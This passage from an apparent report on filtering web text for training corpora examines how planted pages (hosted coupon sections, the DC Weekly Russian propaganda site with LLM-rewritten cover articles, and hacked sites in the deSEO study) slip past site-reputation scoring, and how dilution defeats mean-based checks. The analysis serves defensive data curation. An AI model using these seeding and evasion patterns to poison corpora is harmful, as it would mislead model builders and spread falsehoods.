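| Pooled with the whole site | 0.63, kept | 0.80, kept |
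| Scored as a separate site | 0.30, dropped | 0.80, kept |
| Pooled with the whole site, then penalised by 0.30 | 0.33, dropped | 0.50, dropped |

Scoring pages separately from their site stops clumsy pages from benefiting from the site's good reputation, which is the only reason they pass. It has no effect on fluent pages, because their own scores are high enough to pass. The penalty works on fluent pages too, but only after a person has recognised them.

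The method can still work for very small sections if the builder pulls their scores towards the parent site's average, just as a small site's score moves towards the web's average. If the builder adds one imaginary page at the parent's average, a section with a single page scoring 0.30 on a site averaging 0.80 gets a section score of 0.55. The page's blended score is then 0.7 × 0.55 + 0.3 × 0.30, or 0.475, so it still fails. This assumes that the builder has correctly identified the page as a section of its own. Seeded pages scattered among a site's ordinary sections still share their neighbours' reputation, and so do comments under an article.

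Publishers also influence where sections begin and end, because they choose the URLs. Google warns that moving penalised content to another directory or subdomain of the same domain does not solve the problem, and that it may treat the move as an attempt to evade the policy. Moving the content to a new domain with no reputation is much less likely to cause trouble. A corpus builder who pools by host would score a new subdomain without the content's past reputation, while one who pools by domain would have to find the section again.

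### The European case

Publishers earned income from hosted sections, and some complained to regulators about the policy. On 13 November 2025 the European Commission opened proceedings under the Digital Markets Act, which requires the largest online platforms to deal fairly with the businesses that depend on them. According to JURIST's *EU launches probe into Google’s anti-spam policy* (2025), the Commission said that the policy appeared to affect "a common and legitimate way for publishers to monetise their websites and content". LexisNexis reported that Teresa Ribera, an executive vice-president of the Commission, said it wanted to make sure that news publishers were not losing important revenue at a difficult time. Google answered that the policy protects users from low-quality content and scams.

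The CMA raised similar concerns in January 2026, noting that some publishers had lost a lot of traffic and revenue and that the policy had not affected standalone coupon sites. Google replied in its February filing that a publisher selling an unearned ranking boost will naturally lose money when the boost ends. Publishers may still host partners' pages, promote them to their own readers and sell advertising. Google said that it demotes only the hosted part, not the publisher's own articles.

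Google may penalize coupons hosted on a publisher's site while accepting the same coupons on a standalone coupon site. This looks like unequal treatment, but Google says the cases differ because the hosted page uses a reputation it didn't earn. The dispute is partly over whether a publisher may let others use its reputation. A corpus builder has an easier choice, because a site's record is useful to it only for predicting page quality, and the record no longer does that once someone else has paid to use it.

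Google's evidence that the policy works is mostly anecdotal. It cites the complaints, the views of search consultants and the case of HouseFresh, a product review site whose traffic recovered after enforcement began. Google does not state in the filing how many sites it penalised, how many appealed or how many of those appeals succeeded, so an outsider can't calculate how often the policy penalised an honest section. PPC Land reports that Lars Lofgren, a content strategist, accused the Commission of defending the spam revenue of large publishers while ignoring thousands of independent sites that had lost out because of other Google changes.

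Google partly conceded on 28 August 2026. Under its *Update to the Site Reputation Policy* (2026), from 30 August its manual penalties no longer affect results for people searching from the European Economic Area (the EU, Iceland, Norway and Liechtenstein). For those users, Google may instead separate the section so that it gradually ranks independently of the rest of the site, while the penalties continue elsewhere. Eligible owners can now also take a dispute to mediation after asking Google to reconsider.

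Reuters reported in *Google changes spam policy in EU to avert antitrust fine* that a Commission spokesman welcomed what he called the repeal of the policy and said the Commission would monitor the new approach. Google says it remains committed to the policy. PPC Land points out that a hosted section may rank about the same either way, because separation takes away the reputation it was using. Google has not said how long separation takes, and it did not say in its announcement that the Commission had closed the case.

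Since the change, the same page can be penalized for a reader in London but not for one in Frankfurt. Publishers could track its rankings in both places over the coming months and, if Google separates the section from the host site, estimate how much of the page's position had come from the host's reputation.

Google notifies site owners of a penalty and lets them ask for a review, and regulators took up the owners' complaints in this dispute. When a corpus builder drops a site because of its average score, the owner gets no notice and the site's search traffic doesn't change. Honest owners are therefore unlikely to discover a builder's mistakes, so the builder would have to look for them.

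### A news site built as cover

Someone who wants to spread false claims can also build a whole site around a few planted stories. In December 2023, the BBC and Clemson University's Media Forensics Hub revealed that DC Weekly, which looked like an American news site, was part of a Russian influence operation. In *Generative propaganda*, Wack, Ehrett and colleagues (2025) analysed an almost complete record of its posts, which they had collected before the exposure.

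The operation used the site to spread more than a dozen invented stories, mostly about corruption in Ukraine. One claimed that President Zelensky had bought luxury yachts, and tens of thousands of people repeated it on social media, including members of the US Congress. Most of the site's other articles came from real outlets but ran under the names of journalists who did not exist. Wack and colleagues think these articles served mainly to make the site look authentic.

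The researchers studied the 22,889 articles that DC Weekly posted between April and November 2023, about 94 a day. They do not report how many of these carried the invented stories, or when each one appeared. If there were 15 invented stories, with one page each, about one page in 1,500 would have been planted. In the earlier example of delayed seeding, a site needed about six ordinary pages scoring 0.80 to offset one clumsy page scoring 0.30. On these assumptions, DC Weekly had more than 200 times as many ordinary pages per planted page as that site needed.

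A rule based on the average or spread of a site's page scores would not detect 15 pages out of 22,889. Even if each of the 15 scored 0.5 below the rest, the mean would fall by only 0.0003. A dataset builder who drew pages at random would have to read more than 4,000 for a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one of the 15, and would then have to recognise it as false.

The articles used as cover were slanted too. Before September 2023, most of them were copied from The Gateway Pundit, a hyperpartisan American site, and RT, the Russian state broadcaster. After that the operators used a language model to rewrite other outlets' articles. Notes the model left in some of the text show that the operators had asked for a cynical tone about NATO and US politicians, and for articles that favoured Republicans over Democrats. A dataset builder who wanted to exclude this slant would have to drop much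 of the site, not just the tiny number of pages that describe invented events.

Until 20 September 2023, DC Weekly copied articles almost word for word and often replaced the original outlet's name with its own. Removing near-copies from a corpus would have caught many of these pages, although it might have kept DC Weekly's version and discarded the original. After that date the site rewrote the articles, and searches for passages from them found nothing. The rewritten pages would probably survive the removal of near-copies and count towards the site's average score as original work.

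Rewriting also seems to have made cover easier to produce. Daily output rose to 2.4 times its earlier level, though Wack and colleagues can't rule out that something else changed at the same time. The subjects also became more varied. The average entropy of the topics in each article, which is higher when an article mixes more topics, rose from 0.29 to 0.45.

The team surveyed 880 American adults using articles about the war in Ukraine, ten from before the switch and ten from after it. Articles from both periods made readers more likely to agree with the author's main point, by similar amounts, and readers rated the website as equally credible. The team did not run a quality classifier over the pages. Such classifiers may well favour news writing, since Lucy and colleagues found that a strict filter kept an unusually large share of the pages on news correspondents' sites.

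The researchers identified the rewriting from evidence that page scores don't capture. Many of the new articles matched a story published the same day on one of a few other sites, with the same facts, quotations, and images or video. On the first day of the change, one article carried a notice that OpenAI's GPT-3 had generated it. A dataset builder could search for such notices with little compute, and could check whether most of a site's articles closely follow earlier ones elsewhere. But many honest sites that summarise the news would fail the second check. That check might not single out the planted stories either, since the operation spread its claims through several outlets.

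Within months of DC Weekly's exposure, its operators had launched several similar sites that claimed to be news outlets in other American cities. Each was new and had no bad record, so dropping DC Weekly from a corpus would not have removed them.

### Hacked sites with a good name

Attackers also plant pages on reputable sites by hacking them. *deSEO* (John, Yu and colleagues, 2011) described a campaign that had hacked more than 5,000 legitimate websites, all running the same online-shop software. The attackers added pages about popular search terms, and these pages sent visitors to fake virus warnings. The sites' own pages kept working normally, which made the hacked sites harder to detect.

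The team searched Google for 120 terms, half of them trending and half taken from attackers' pages, and 43 of the searches returned at least one malicious link in the top 100 results. On Bing, only one did. The team thinks the method works because it combines the hacked sites' existing reputation with relevant text and dense links between the planted pages. Each hacked site in the campaign linked to about 200 others on average, so the attackers were creating new link evidence as well as using what the sites already had.

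Each of these sites carried about 8,000 planted pages, so they do not fit the pattern of isolated seeding. Suppose a shop has 200 pages of its own that score 0.80, and the planted ones score 0.30. The site's mean falls to 0.31. The planted pages fail, but so do the shop's own pages, whose blended score drops to 0.46. Scoring each section separately would keep the shop's pages at 0.80, because a single script generated the planted pages and their addresses all began the same way. The 0.30 is a guess, since the attackers assembled their pages from snippets of search results and nobody has run a quality classifier over them.

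Search engine crawlers visited almost half of the hacked sites within four hours of the break-in and nearly 85 per cent within a day. An owner who noticed the damage after a week would have been too late to keep the new pages out of a crawl.

The team's detection system, also called deSEO, looked for sites that had changed over time. It took web addresses that contained trending search terms and checked whether the part before those terms had appeared on the same site in June 2010. It then grouped sites with similar new addresses and kept the groups whose pages had suspiciously similar numbers of links. A person checked the remaining groups.

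| Stage | September 2010 | January 2011 |
|---|---|---|
| Sites with trending terms in their addresses | 428,430 | 512,617 |
| Those with a new kind of address since June 2010 | 136,387 | 211,225 |
| Groups of similar sites | 290 | 272 |
| Groups with suspiciously uniform pages | 14 | 16 |
| Groups that a person confirmed as malicious | 9 | 11 |

A new kind of address on a site was a weak signal on its own, since 32 per cent of the sites had one in September and 41 per cent in January. The system identified 957 hacked sites, fewer than 1 in 200 of those that had changed. It succeeded because the attackers had used the same script on many sites, so the planted pages were alike across otherwise unrelated sites. The team checked the links that its final patterns had matched in search results and found no false alarms, but it could not count the hacked sites it had missed.

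To save work, the researchers left out the 10,000 most popular websites, which they assumed were well managed. This also relied on site reputation, and it meant that a planted page on a famous site would not have contributed to the patterns. A dataset builder who exempts trusted sites from checks risks missing planted pages in the same way.

The team found a second campaign that comes closer to isolated seeding. It used 120 altered pages on hacked blogs, each with 500 links promoting malicious pages elsewhere. The attackers showed these links only to search engines' crawlers, while ordinary visitors saw the original page. A corpus builder who checked such a page in a browser would find nothing wrong, even if the archived copy was full of planted text.

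John and colleagues noticed that many of the hacked sites had been fairly inactive before the attack, and that the planted pages had little to do with the site's home page and were sometimes in another language. They suggest that search engines rank new pages lower on sites that had been inactive. A corpus builder could do something similar by ignoring a site's old record when pages appear after a long gap. An expired domain with a new owner would then need a new score, and so would the site of a museum that had closed for two years, but the museum's good articles would still pass on their own page scores.
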